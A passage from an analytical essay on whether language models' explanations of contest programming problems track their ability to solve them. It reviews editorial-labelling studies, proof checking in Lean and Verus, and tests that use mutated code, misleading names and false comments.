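That calculation treats the 22 editorials as independent, but they aren't, because two models wrote about the same 11 problems and one person labelled them all. A stronger model will tend to write both better editorials and better programs, which could produce a link in the table even if we could learn nothing about a model's program for a particular problem from its explanation of that problem. Differences in difficulty could also produce a link, since easy problems tend to be easier both to explain and to solve.

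Looking at each model separately removes the first of these worries. GPT-5's programs passed for 8 of its 9 correct editorials and neither of its 2 incorrect ones. DeepSeek-R1's passed for 4 of its 6 correct editorials and none of its 5 incorrect ones. If labels and verdicts were unrelated within each model, the chance of both splits would be 9/165 × 15/330, or about 0.0025, which is larger than 0.0007 but still small.

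Comparing the two models on the same problem controls for difficulty. On five problems, one model's editorial was correct and the other's was not. On four of these, the program from the correct editorial passed and the other failed, and on the fifth both failed. GPT-5 wrote the correct editorial for three of the four, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote it for the other, Dependency Flood. In that problem, the task is to decide whether a university can add a prerequisite between two courses without creating a chain too long to finish in K semesters. The answer depends on the longest chain leading up to the first course and the longest chain leading on from the second. DeepSeek-R1's editorial tracked both, while GPT-5's tracked only chains leading up to a course. The link between correct editorials and passing programs is therefore not fully explained by GPT-5 being the better model or by some problems being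 easy, although five problems are too few to estimate its strength.

Three of the programs failed despite a correct editorial. Two ran out of time and one crashed. One of the slow programs, written by DeepSeek-R1, used the right method but converted a number to text every time it checked one.

### What the incorrect editorials got wrong

Only one of the 22 editorials got a crucial part of the problem wrong, by adding a constraint that the problem didn't contain. Five of the seven incorrect editorials, including that one, proposed a method that doesn't work. The other two proposed a method that works but is too slow.

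Both models failed on Arts and Computing Students. In this problem, a row of seats is divided into neighbouring pairs, and each seat holds a computing student (C), an arts student (A) or nobody. A student may move into an adjacent empty seat. Every computing student must end up paired with an arts student.

DeepSeek-R1's editorial wrongly assumed that students could move freely. They can only slide, so they can never pass each other. In one of the problem statement's examples, the row AAA.CCAC has four arts students (A) and three computing students (C), so free movement would give every C a partner. But their order has to stay AAACCAC, so the last C must sit with the A just before it. The C before that A can then only sit with another C, so the correct answer is "no".

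GPT-5's editorial kept the order but went through the row from left to right, pairing unlike neighbours whenever it could. The expert gave a counterexample with five pairs of seats and nine students in the order AACAACCAA. GPT-5's method splits them as A, AC, A, AC, CA, A, which needs six pairs of seats, but splitting them as AA, CA, AC, CA, A needs only five. According to the gold editorial, many human teams also rushed into a similar wrong greedy method. For the keystone argument, this means that people also make at least some of the mistakes found in models' explanations, and an examiner who knows the common mistakes could test for them.

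The algorithm tags were a poor guide to correctness. The models' tags matched the expert's tags for the gold editorial on 13 of the 22 editorials. For one problem, both models were correct using a different approach from the gold editorial's. GPT-5's editorial for Dependency Flood had the right tag but gave the wrong algorithm. This agrees with the 2023 hint experiments, in which giving GPT-3.5 the name of an algorithm didn't help it solve any problems.

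### From 22 editorials to the whole set

Labelling editorials this closely can take several hours, and few people are qualified to do it. Hadhoud and colleagues therefore used Gemini 3 Pro to judge the rest, giving it the problem, the gold editorial and the expert's marking scheme. On the 22 editorials that the expert had labelled, its verdict on correctness matched the expert's in 18 cases (82%, kappa 0.61). It gave the same reason as the expert for 5 of the 7 incorrect editorials, but its rating of how badly wrong they were matched for only 3.

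Judge and expert also agreed 95% of the time on whether an editorial omitted a crucial detail, but kappa was zero, with only one such omission in the expert's labels. The validation therefore supports the judge's labels for correctness but provides almost no evidence about whether the judge can detect a misread problem. It also covered only one exam and two models, and the judge could still have the biases found in other model judges.

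Across all 83 problems, the judge's correctness label was the best predictor of success for every one of the 19 models. Phi, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, ranged from 0.39 for Llama-3.1-405B to 0.79 for GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi-K2, and was 0.65 for GPT-5. The expert's table gives a phi of 0.75, so the results from the larger set roughly agree with those from the smaller one. Matching tags were less strongly and less consistently linked to success. Longer editorials were associated with failure for several models, including GPT-5, probably because harder problems take more explaining.

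The researchers also had three open models write programs from editorials by five strong models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Every coder did at least as well with another model's editorial as with its own, and often much better. Some did better with a model's editorial than with the gold one. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues had similarly found that the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did about as well with editorials from the reasoning model QwQ-32B as with human ones.

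These transfers show that a correct editorial describes the algorithm well enough for a different model to use it. In some pairings, the coder solved more problems from a writer's editorials than the writer did itself, so the writer's explanations were better than its own programs suggested. The coder's high score depended on ideas it got from the editorials and hadn't found itself.

### How much of the link is built in

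The link between editorials and programs in this study comes partly from its design. The models wrote their programs from the editorials and were told to "follow these exactly". A model that follows a wrong editorial will usually write a wrong program, even for a problem it could have solved without the editorial. None of the seven incorrect editorials produced an accepted program, which is good evidence that programs written from wrong editorials fail, but weaker evidence that a model that explains a problem badly can't solve it.

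One could test that by comparing each editorial's label with a program that the same model wrote without seeing the editorial. Hadhoud and colleagues had such programs for all 83 problems from their code-only condition, but they do not report the comparison. All their correlations use the programs written from the editorials.

The totals give a partial answer. GPT-OSS-120B solved 34 problems directly and 26 from its own editorials, so it must have solved at least eight directly that it failed after explaining. In each case, either the editorial was wrong and the model could solve a problem it explained badly, or the editorial was right and the model failed to carry it out. Either way, the editorial was a misleading sign of what the model could do. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1 solved at least 14 problems only after writing an editorial, so judging it by its direct programs would have understated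 what it could work out.

Some of these switches may be due to chance, since each model had only one attempt per condition. But a net loss of eight problems out of 34 is large, and GPT-OSS-120B ran at a setting that removes most of the randomness from its output. Hadhoud and colleagues suggest that a subtly wrong or overcomplicated editorial can lock a model into a flawed plan. A model that writes the program directly can still change its approach partway through.

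### Editorials and programs written separately

Zhang and colleagues avoided the built-in link by asking for editorials and programs separately. They used 200 problems from AtCoder's beginner contests, with levels from A (the easiest) to F. o3-mini scored each editorial against a human one, and the programs had to pass the official tests. The prompt for programs also asked for a short analysis before the code, but the model being tested didn't see the editorial it had written.

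Models that were better at explaining solutions were generally better at solving the problems, and both scores fell as the problems got harder. Editorial scores were up to 20 points higher than code scores, and the gap was largest on problems of medium difficulty. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of turning an analysis into a program. That is probably part of the reason, but a judge scoring an editorial may also overlook a missing corner case that the tests would catch in the code.

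These are averages over many problems, so they don't show whether a model solved the same problems that it explained well. Suppose a model explains 60 out of 100 problems correctly and solves 50. It might have correctly explained all 50 of the problems it solved, or only 10 of them. The overlap is surely closer to 50 than to 10, since easy problems are easy both to explain and to solve, but confirming this would require comparing the results problem by problem.

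Giving the models their own editorials hardly changed how many problems they solved. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that a model's analysis and its code largely come from the same view of the problem, so writing an editorial adds little when that view is right and doesn't correct it when it is wrong. Their error analysis fits this account. They compared which tests each failed program passed, and most pairs of model-written programs had a similarity above 0.8, where 1 would mean failing exactly the same tests. Human programs failed in much more varied ways. Generating more programs from the same model mostly repeated its mistakes.

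Explaining and solving might go together without either one causing the other. A model that has misread how students move between seats will probably describe and program the wrong method. We can then learn about its program from its explanation, because both reflect the same mistake.

Scores for writing test cases followed a different pattern. Each model wrote code to generate inputs, and an official solution supplied the correct outputs. The model succeeded on a problem if its tests caught every wrong program that people had submitted. Scores were lowest on the medium problems C and D and rose again on E and F, where they sometimes exceeded the scores for editorials and code. The researchers suggest that the medium problems have more special cases, while the hardest ones mainly require a more advanced algorithm. The number and variety of wrong human submissions also differ between problems,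 which could explain some of the pattern.

Human editorials helped the models a lot with solving problems but did not noticeably improve the tests they wrote. Correct human programs did improve the tests, especially on the hardest problems. An editorial gives the general method, whereas a good test often targets a detail of the implementation. So even if an explanation is good evidence that a model can solve a problem, it may be weak evidence that the model knows where solutions tend to fail.

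The models also wrote tests that their own programs passed too easily. When a model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, its programs' pass rate was up to 40 points higher than on the official tests. When the expected outputs came from a correct solution instead, the pass rate was at most 5 points higher. Much of the larger gap probably arises because the model makes the same mistake in the program and in the expected outputs. An examiner who wants an independent check on an explanation therefore shouldn't rely on tests written by the same model.

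### Contest problems in 2026

The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and the best systems since then are much better. At the ICPC World Finals in September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems within the five-hour limit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model solved the last on its ninth submission.

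The system that won the AtCoder finals in July 2026 scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). It combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small program that let it spend more computation on each problem. It needed about three hours and several attempts for one problem and longer for the last, whereas in earlier contests it had usually solved everything within an hour. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI's models had not been good enough to enter this division a year earlier.

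The NVIDIA system described in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* had a smaller lead at the International Olympiad in Informatics in August. Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) reports that Xu Qiwen of China was the best of the nearly 400 contestants. After the contest, the team ran a simpler version of the system five times. Its average score was still 23 points above Xu's, and its lowest was 3 points below Xu's.

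These results come from systems that try many times. For each olympiad problem, NVIDIA's system wrote up to 200 programs in each of four rounds and 1,000 in a fifth. It submitted ten per round and used the scores to guide the next round. Models still fail fairly often with a single attempt. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* reports the same team's tests of several open models on older contests. GLM-5.2, the best on two of the three sets, earned 66.0% of the points at the 2025 olympiad and solved 65.7% of the problems from the 2025 ICPC World Finals. It solved 83.8% of LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of olympiad-level problems.

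If a system writes 1,800 programs and keeps the one that scores best, the programs may follow hundreds of different plans, many of them wrong, so it isn't clear which explanation to compare with the system's success. With one editorial and one program per problem, the comparison is well defined, and open models fail often enough on a single attempt for it to work.

As solving approaches 100%, though, the comparison loses its power. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model solves 98 of 100 problems and explains 90 of them correctly. The strongest possible link would put both failures among the 10 bad explanations. Even then, the other 8 bad explanations would accompany working programs, and phi would be only

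(90 × 2 − 0 × 8) / √(90 × 10 × 98 × 2) = 180 / 420 ≈ 0.43.

That is the highest value possible here, yet it is close to the lowest that Hadhoud and colleagues found for any model. A low correlation in a very strong model would therefore not show that its explanations were unrelated to its ability to solve problems, because there would be too few failures for the explanations to predict. Gold editorials would also stop being informative, since they could add at most two points to the model's score. A teacher who took the model's high solve rate as a guarantee of good explanations would be wrong about one problem in ten.

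Models would fail again on harder problems, but their explanations would also be harder to grade. No human finalist solved problem E at the AtCoder finals, and very few people could tell whether a new explanation of such a problem is correct, particularly if it departs from the official solution. On ordinary contest problems, most of the remaining bad explanations will come with programs that pass.

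## Can a model solve a problem without being able to say why the solution works?

Programming contests don't require contestants to explain their solutions, so a person or model can get a program accepted without any argument that it is correct. Someone could solve Sign Swap, for instance, by guessing the rule from a few examples without knowing why the rule works.

### Getting accepted without an argument

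Guessing is a normal way to solve some contest problems. One example in Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, is the Codeforces problem Colouring Game. Its difficult part comes down to a simpler game, in which two players take turns to remove two neighbouring cells from a row, and a player who can't move loses. A move in a row of n cells leaves two shorter rows, with i and n − 2 − i cells. Game theorists give each row a number called its Grundy value:

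G(n) = the smallest of 0, 1, 2, … that differs from G(i) ⊕ G(n − 2 − i) for every i,

where ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit (exclusive-or). The player to move loses if the values of all the rows on the board combine to 0.

The problem allows half a million cells, so computing every value this way would take far too long. But a contestant who prints the first few hundred will see that they repeat every 34 values from n = 100 onwards. A program that relies on this repetition gets accepted, whether or not its author knows why the pattern continues.

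A fairly short argument shows that the pattern never ends. Suppose the contestant has checked that G(m) = G(m − 34) for every m from 100 to 201. In a row of 202 or more cells, every move leaves at least one piece of 100 or more, and shortening that piece by 34 doesn't change its Grundy value. So any value that a move can reach from a row of n cells can also be reached from a row of n − 34, and a similar argument works in reverse. The two rows therefore have the same Grundy value. A contestant who knew this argument would write the same short program as one who had only the table.

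A solver who recognizes the type of problem can also reuse a template without remembering why it works. A template is ready-made code for a standard method, such as finding the shortest route through a network. Zheng and colleagues found that models did well on problems that can be solved this way, and they point out that the templates appear word for word in training data.

A wrong program can pass weak tests. If Sign Swap allowed zeros but no test contained one, the judge would accept the usual program. That program fails on lists such as [0, −1], so there would be no correct argument that it works. *AetherCode* names low-quality tests as one reason evaluations have overstated how well models program.

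Repeated attempts make guessing more effective, because the judge rejects wrong guesses. Zheng and colleagues found that allowing ten attempts raised the contest rating of OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium setting, from 1,793 to 2,334. The five categories that improved most included game theory, greedy methods and problems with many special cases. Zheng and colleagues note that solvers can often solve these with educated guesses. A high score from many attempts is therefore weaker evidence that the solver knows why its solutions work than the same score from a single attempt.

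### What olympiad medallists found in 2025

For *LiveCodeBench Pro*, medallists from international contests labelled 584 problems by the skills each requires. With one attempt per problem and no tools, the best model solved 83.1% of the easy problems, 53.5% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. The medallists also reviewed, line by line, 125 rejected submissions from o3-mini and 125 from people with similar ratings. The model's rejected submissions were mostly sound code for a wrong idea. It made 34 more errors than the people did in the logic of the algorithm, but 25 fewer in the logic of the implementation.

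Zheng and colleagues also report that models often gave confident but incorrect justifications. This is a good reason to distrust a fluent justification, but it is only indirect evidence that models give wrong reasons for right answers, because the experts' error analysis covered rejected programs. A wrong justification for a wrong program may accurately describe the mistaken idea behind it. Someone would have to read the justifications for accepted programs to find out how often a working program comes with a bad one.

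The 2025 paper's scores are now out of date. LLM Stats' *LiveCodeBench Pro* page lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at a rating of 2,887, compared with 2,116 for the best model in the paper, and AI systems have since beaten the best human finalists in live contests. These results also measure programs rather than justifications, so machine-checked proofs are better evidence of whether models' justifications have caught up with their programs.

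### The right verdict with the wrong rule

In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) gave models a program and the numbered rules of a small language similar to C. Each model had to say whether the program would run or stop with an error and, if there was an error, which rule described it. The researchers could grade both the verdict and the reason automatically. They took 491 working programs and made five faulty versions of each, for instance by adding a division by zero.

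One five-line program sets a variable to 0 and then takes the remainder of 156 divided by that variable. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B correctly answered that the program was invalid and identified the error as "modulo by zero", but it cited Rule 24, which is unrelated to the error, instead of Rule 23. Marinov and colleagues mark such answers as wrong, though they call the verbal explanation "essentially right". This looks more like a citation mistake than a failure to identify the reason.

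On short human-written programs, the three strongest models cited a wrong rule in only 1 to 3% of their answers, and they missed the error altogether far more often. On machine-generated programs with a median length of 786 lines, the share of answers citing a wrong rule rose to between 10 and 17%. It is more plausible that models had no reason for their verdicts on these longer programs. Five-sixths of the programs were faulty, so a model that had lost track of a long one could answer "error" and usually be right. A correct verdict alone was therefore weak evidence that a model had found the fault, and asking for the rule exposed some of the guesses.

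Marinov and colleagues also changed the language so that familiar symbols swapped meanings. For example, + meant subtraction. With one of the two formats for the rules, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B's accuracy on the short programs fell from 99% to 77% when meanings were swapped, but only to 98% when the symbols were unfamiliar. Some of its correct answers under the normal rules may therefore have come from familiarity with C, even when it cited the right rule. All the models in the study were open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, so the error rates are weak evidence about the largest models of late 2026.

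### Puzzles with and without a program

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to infer the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, every plus-shaped yellow cluster turns light blue. A correct final grid earns full credit, so the solver never has to state the rule.

*The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a model has to state its solution as a program. The researchers gave 120 puzzles to Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the answer-only condition, the model produced each final grid directly, twelve times, and the researchers chose two answers by majority vote because the test allows two attempts. In the other conditions, the model wrote programs to turn each "before" grid into its "after" grid. The researchers ranked the programs by how many examples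 they reproduced and used the best to produce the final answer. In one of these conditions, a search procedure also modified the model's programs.

The model solved 93 puzzles in the answer-only condition and 68 in the best program condition. It solved 28 puzzles only by answering directly and another 7 only by writing programs.

Only direct answers solved 28 of the puzzles, but this doesn't show that the model knew the answers without being able to say why they were right. For 27 of the 28, at least one program used a wrong rule that reproduced every example and then failed on the new grid. Suppose that every plus in the examples has five cells and no other yellow cluster does. The rule "recolour every yellow cluster of five cells" then fits all the examples, but it fails if the new grid contains an L with five cells. A few examples always fit many such rules, and the designers of the puzzles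 count on people to choose the same one.

The difficulty of working in code explains part of the gap. The programs were supposed to use a special vocabulary of 91 functions. When the researchers also tried ordinary Python, the number of puzzles that only direct answers could solve fell from 28 to 21. Errors in choosing among programs explain some more of the gap. With 16 programs per puzzle, the selection method failed to choose an available correct program for 8 to 11 puzzles.

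Poor coding probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because the gap grew with a newer model. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 110 with direct answers and 73 with Python programs. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues can't rule out that the models had seen the public puzzles in training, and that exposure might help more with reproducing a grid from memory than with writing a program.

The label "answer-only" also exaggerates the contrast. The models reasoned before they answered, and Gemini 3.8 Flash used almost as much text per answer as per program. It may often have worked out the rule in words, but the study didn't grade that reasoning. A more direct test would have the model commit to an answer and then state the rule behind it, in a sentence or a program. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues say they did not try the program version. As it stands, the gap is better evidence that models have difficulty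 putting the intended rule into code than that they had no reason for their answers.

The programs scored lower, but they can be checked against the examples. Programs that failed an example almost never got the new grid right, so the researchers could safely discard them. The search procedure used the same check to improve programs without calling the model again, which solved about nine more puzzles. The system could also stop early once it had two programs that fitted the examples but gave different answers, leaving up to 49% of its allotted model calls unused. Stopping at the first program that fitted left 73% unused but solved about ten fewer puzzles. A wrong program is also easier to diagnose than a wrong grid, because a reader can find the words "five cells" in it.

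### Proofs that a computer can check

A program can fit every example or pass every test and still be wrong on some other input. A proof of correctness covers all inputs, and software such as Lean, Dafny or Verus can check it. Whoever writes the proof needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. If the program has a loop, the proof usually also needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true each time the computer reaches the start of the loop. This program finds the largest number in a list:

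```
m = a[0]
i = 1
while i < len(a):
    if a[i] > m:
        m = a[i]
    i = i + 1
```

A suitable invariant is "i is at least 1 and at most the length of the list, and m is the largest of the first i numbers". It is true at the start, when i is 1 and m is the first number. If it is true before a pass through the loop, it is true afterwards, because the pass sets m to the larger of m and the next number and adds 1 to i. The loop has to stop because i keeps growing. At that point i equals the length of the list, so m is the largest number in the list.

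Like the key idea of Sign Swap, the invariant appears nowhere in the code, so finding it requires analyzing the program, not just describing it. A checked proof also has to state its assumptions. The proof above, for example, assumes that the list contains at least one number. A proof checker would have rejected GPT-4's 2023 argument for the reordering problem, which never used the fact that the numbers are positive.

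In May 2026, models were still far better at writing contest programs than at proving them correct. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,006 problems from LeetCode and Codeforces, with programs in Rust and proofs for Verus. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.51% of the problems, but when given a correct program and its specification, it produced a valid proof for only 13.82%.

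Five months later, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved every program in the collection correct in Lean. The median proof took 3.4 minutes. The conditions were easier in one respect, because Claude could run Lean and revise its proofs without limit, whereas GPT-5.5 had a single attempt. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore also gave Claude the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. So both the newer model and the feedback probably helped, and on problems of this difficulty the gap between solving and proving has nearly closed.

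Some of these proofs contain the explanation a good teacher would give. One program reverses the digits of a number by moving them one at a time from `cur` to `res`. For 123, the pair (`cur`, `res`) goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and finally (0, 321). Claude's invariant is that finishing the reversal from any of these pairs gives the same answer. The published Verus proof uses nearly the same invariant. Claude did not have that proof while working, but could have seen it in training. The invariant takes two lines, but the whole Lean proof added about 150, and most readers would learn little from the rest.

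A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification, which may be incomplete. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) describe a specification for "find the maximum" that requires only a result of at least 0. A program that always returns 0 satisfies it, even on [5, 3, 7]. When they reproduced an earlier method with Claude Opus 4.7, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of simple exercises. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no stated requirement on the result, so the verifier had checked only basic properties, such as whether the program terminates. In their own system, which ties every proof to a separate specification, 11 to 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. Incomplete specifications are a likely cause, though the tests can't confirm this.

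Writing a complete specification is difficult even with expert review. Xie and colleagues found 60 incomplete ones in their own collection, including one that accepted −9 and −8 as positions in a list. GPT-5.5 wrote adequate specifications for 57.16% of the problems. In the October study, Claude worked from specifications that people had reviewed. Its proofs therefore show that it could justify the programs, but not that it could have worked out each problem's requirements on its own.

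### A guarantee and an account of why

The discrete Fourier transform breaks n samples of a signal down into n frequencies. The standard method, the fast Fourier transform of 1965, takes about n log n operations. In October 2026, an OpenAI model found a method that takes slightly fewer. Cook (2026) calls it faster only "in some VERY theoretical sense" in *Faster Fourier Transform*. On 24 November, OpenAI published a proof that the true minimum is roughly n√(log n). Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the result counts steps that each form a weighted sum of two values already available. For a million samples, log n is about 20 (in base 2) and its square root about 4.5, but the formula leaves out constant factors, so computers won't necessarily run the transform four times faster.

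The result comes with a Lean proof, which Maier says an outsider has rebuilt and rechecked. Anyone who trusts Lean and has read the statement of the theorem can be sure that the method works and that no other method does much better. They may still not know where the square root comes from, or whether the method would work for a slightly different transform. Answering those questions requires an explanation of why the method works.

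Experts have met this difference in other results from OpenAI's models. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen discusses a proof that goes beyond a theorem Yuen published in 2016. Yuen presumed the new proof was correct because it had a Lean version, but expected to need time to digest it. Yuen also called the model's reasoning document "interesting but opaque". Even so, Yuen could already see that the proof started where the 2016 paper had left off and brought in techniques from other areas of mathematics, which a yes-or-no verdict from Lean could not have shown.

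Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, examines a method from October, found by an OpenAI model, that multiplies very large numbers in fewer than n log n steps. Harvey had not checked most of the details but found the result plausible, and remarked that most OpenAI employees do not understand the papers the company released. Long discussions with Claude Fable 5.1, another company's model, helped Harvey, an expert, understand the new algorithms. Harvey's use of a second model doesn't show that the OpenAI model couldn't explain its own method, since it had written the paper Harvey was trying to understand.

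People can also be right without being able to say why. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^ω steps, and many computer scientists were confident that the smallest possible ω was 2. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls doubting for decades that this confidence was justified, without having any strong argument that ω was larger than 2. In November, OpenAI's model proved that the smallest possible ω is exactly 9/4.

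## Does the explanation follow what the program does, or its names and familiarity?

A correct explanation is usually good evidence that its writer worked through the program, but a language model can often produce the same explanation with less work. A function called `binary_search` probably performs a binary search, a comment may give the purpose of the next line, and the problem statement describes what the program should do. If the problem is old, the model may also have seen its editorial in training. When the program is correct and its names and comments are true, the code and these other sources all lead to the same explanation, so readers can't tell from the explanation which of them the model used.

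In an example from *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026), a model had to predict the output of a program that counts the ways to choose two things from three. The program's main method was named `binomialCoefficient`. The model went straight from that name to the textbook formula, used it to calculate the answer, and did little analysis of the loops. The answer was right, but a model working this way would give the same answer even if the loops contained a mistake.

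An examiner can rule out each source separately:

| Possible source | Test | Version for Sign Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Replace them with placeholders or false names | Rename `h`, the count of negatives, to `positives` |
| Comments | Remove or falsify them | Write "sort the numbers by size" beside the third line |
| Problem statement | Withhold it | Show only the four lines of code |
| Memory of an editorial | Use a new problem | Not possible, as the problem has been public for years |

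Removing a source shows whether the model needs it. Falsifying it shows whether the model trusts it over the code.

Withholding the problem statement limits what the examiner can ask, because a reader can't say why a program solves a problem without knowing the problem. But if a model sees only the four lines of Sign Swap and discusses exchanging signs, it has almost certainly recognized the problem.

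### A changed Sign Swap program

Changing the program itself works against all four sources at once, because the names, comments, statement and editorial then all point to something the program no longer does. Suppose the third line of Sign Swap tests whether i is at most h, instead of less than h:

```
b = [-abs(v) if i <= h else abs(v) for i, v in enumerate(a)]
```

Positions start at 0, so the program now puts a minus sign on the first h + 1 numbers, one too many. The list [−1, 2, 3] is already in order, so the right answer is "yes", but h is 1, so the program builds [−1, −2, 3] and prints "no". The list [3, 1, 2] has no negative numbers, so no move is legal and the right answer is "no", but the program builds [−3, 1, 2] and prints "yes".

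An explanation based on the code has to mention the extra minus sign, while one based on the familiar solution will say that the program puts all the minus signs at the front and checks the order, which is true only of the original program. An explanation such as "it rearranges the signs and checks whether the list is sorted" fits both programs, so the examiner can't use it to tell whether the model followed the code or the familiar solution.

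The change is easy to miss because the changed program still gives the right answers on [3, −2, 4] and [1, −2, 3, −4], the two lists that would reveal the most common human misunderstandings of the problem. A model that checked its explanation against only those lists would find no errors.

### Explanations of faulty programs

Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on a larger scale in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*. They made small changes to programs, asked a model to explain each version "in plain English", and checked whether a person could identify the change by comparing the two explanations. They gave the model only the code, in a fresh session each time.

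On 50 short programs written by people, with three changes to each, GPT-4's explanations revealed 49.3% of the changes and GPT-5.2's revealed 85.3%. In a separate set of 12 programs, GPT-4's score fell as the programs got larger, from 76.5% for single functions to 17.3% for programs that run several processes at once.

In some of the failures, GPT-4 clearly described the familiar program. Khatib and colleagues deleted the line of a merge sort that moves an index forward, and GPT-4 still wrote that the index moves forward. They changed a function called `get_min` to return the last element of a heap instead of the first, and GPT-4 still wrote that it returns the smallest. Other explanations contained nothing false but were too general to reveal the change. The study counts both kinds as failures and doesn't report how many there were of each, so the 50.7% that GPT-4 missed is an upper limit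 on how often it described the original program. The prompt also didn't ask for detail, and even a good short summary omits some details.

People also describe what a faulty program was meant to do. Most of Pelchen's students did this with the sorting routine, but their exam asked for the intent. A prompt that tests whether a model follows the code should ask what the code does as written, preferably on a specific input.

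An accurate plain-language description of a program's behaviour is usually precise enough to reveal its bugs. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) examined bugs in programs written by two models and found that such a description would let a reader spot 156 of 191 bugs in DeepSeek's programs and 169 of 203 in Claude Opus's. A description of what the program was meant to do would hide these bugs. In a typical case, the program filtered out records that the user wanted to keep.

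Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, detect reliance on a familiar program without grading any prose. They show the model only a changed version of the program, along with an input on which the original and changed versions give different outputs, and ask for the output. If the model gives the original program's output, they count a reversion.

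This measure needs programs with many possible outputs. Sign Swap prints only "yes" or "no", so every wrong answer about the changed program would count as a reversion, even if the model was guessing. Asking for the list b would be better. On [−1, 2, 3], the answer [−1, −2, 3] follows the changed code, [−1, 2, 3] follows the original, and anything else is an ordinary mistake.

Yang and colleagues tested ten models released between November 2023 and March 2025. On common list functions such as sorting and searching, the earlier models did well on the originals but poorly on the changed versions, where they often reverted. On random programs sampled from a small artificial language, the same models did about equally badly on both versions and seldom reverted. We would expect this if familiarity caused the reversions, because neither version of a random program is familiar.

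### Misleading names

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, changed the names in programs without changing what the programs did. One version used placeholders such as `func0` and `var1`, and another used names from an unrelated program. In the most informative experiment, a model saw the code and had to choose between a description of the real program and a description of the program the false names came from.

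| Model | Original names | Placeholders | False names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

The placeholders made almost no difference for the last three models, so these models could choose the correct description from the code alone. But when the names were false, they followed the names instead of the code and chose the wrong description 21 to 27% of the time.

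In another task, GPT-3.5 had to finish a function that computes how far numbers lie from their average. It succeeded with the original names and when placeholders replaced them. When the function was called `even_odd_count`, the model wrote code that counts even and odd numbers, although the existing first line computed an average. Shen and colleagues also tried warning models that the names might be false and telling them to replace the names before answering. This recovered only part of the performance lost on summaries.

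They also tested whether models could name a variable's type, such as a number or a list, when the surrounding code determines it. Renaming the variable changed accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points, and none of the changes were statistically significant. So the models didn't follow names regardless of the code. But this control renamed only one variable, while the other tests renamed the function and all its local variables, which may explain part of the smaller effect.

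The code in these tests came mostly from ordinary software, where names are long and descriptive, unlike those in contest programs. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) found that the median variable name was about two characters long in contest solutions and eight in a collection of ordinary Python classes. When they removed the names from the classes, the models' summary scores fell by 11 to 29 points. GPT-4o's summary of a Minesweeper game, for example, no longer mentioned Minesweeper and instead described updates to a grid line by line. On contest solutions, the change in score ranged from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 0.7.

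So names probably contribute little to most explanations of contest solutions. But renaming can't show whether a model works through a contest program or recognizes a well-known solution by its shape, because it could do either without the names. Changing what the program does can distinguish the two.

### False comments

*CodeCrash* (2025) tests the effect of comments by inserting plausible but false ones beside assignments, loops, conditions and return statements. Its templates include the comment that a variable "does not affect any logic or output". Beside the second line of Sign Swap, this would mean that the count of negatives doesn't matter, but the next line uses that count to place every minus sign, so a model can detect the false comment from those two lines.

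Models don't always notice when code conflicts with its documentation, even when asked. *CASCADE* (2026) describes a method that is documented as case-insensitive but whose code is case-sensitive. GPT-4.1-mini usually answered no when asked whether the code and documentation were inconsistent. When asked instead whether they were consistent, it sometimes answered no, and once it gave the right reason. This is a single example with a small model, but it shows that the wording of the question can change the verdict.

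Text inside the program can have the same effect as a comment. Khatib and colleagues changed a function that prints customers' wallet balances so that it printed the contents of their shopping carts, but left the label "Wallet: " in place. GPT-4 still explained that the function prints wallet balances.

### Memory of old problems

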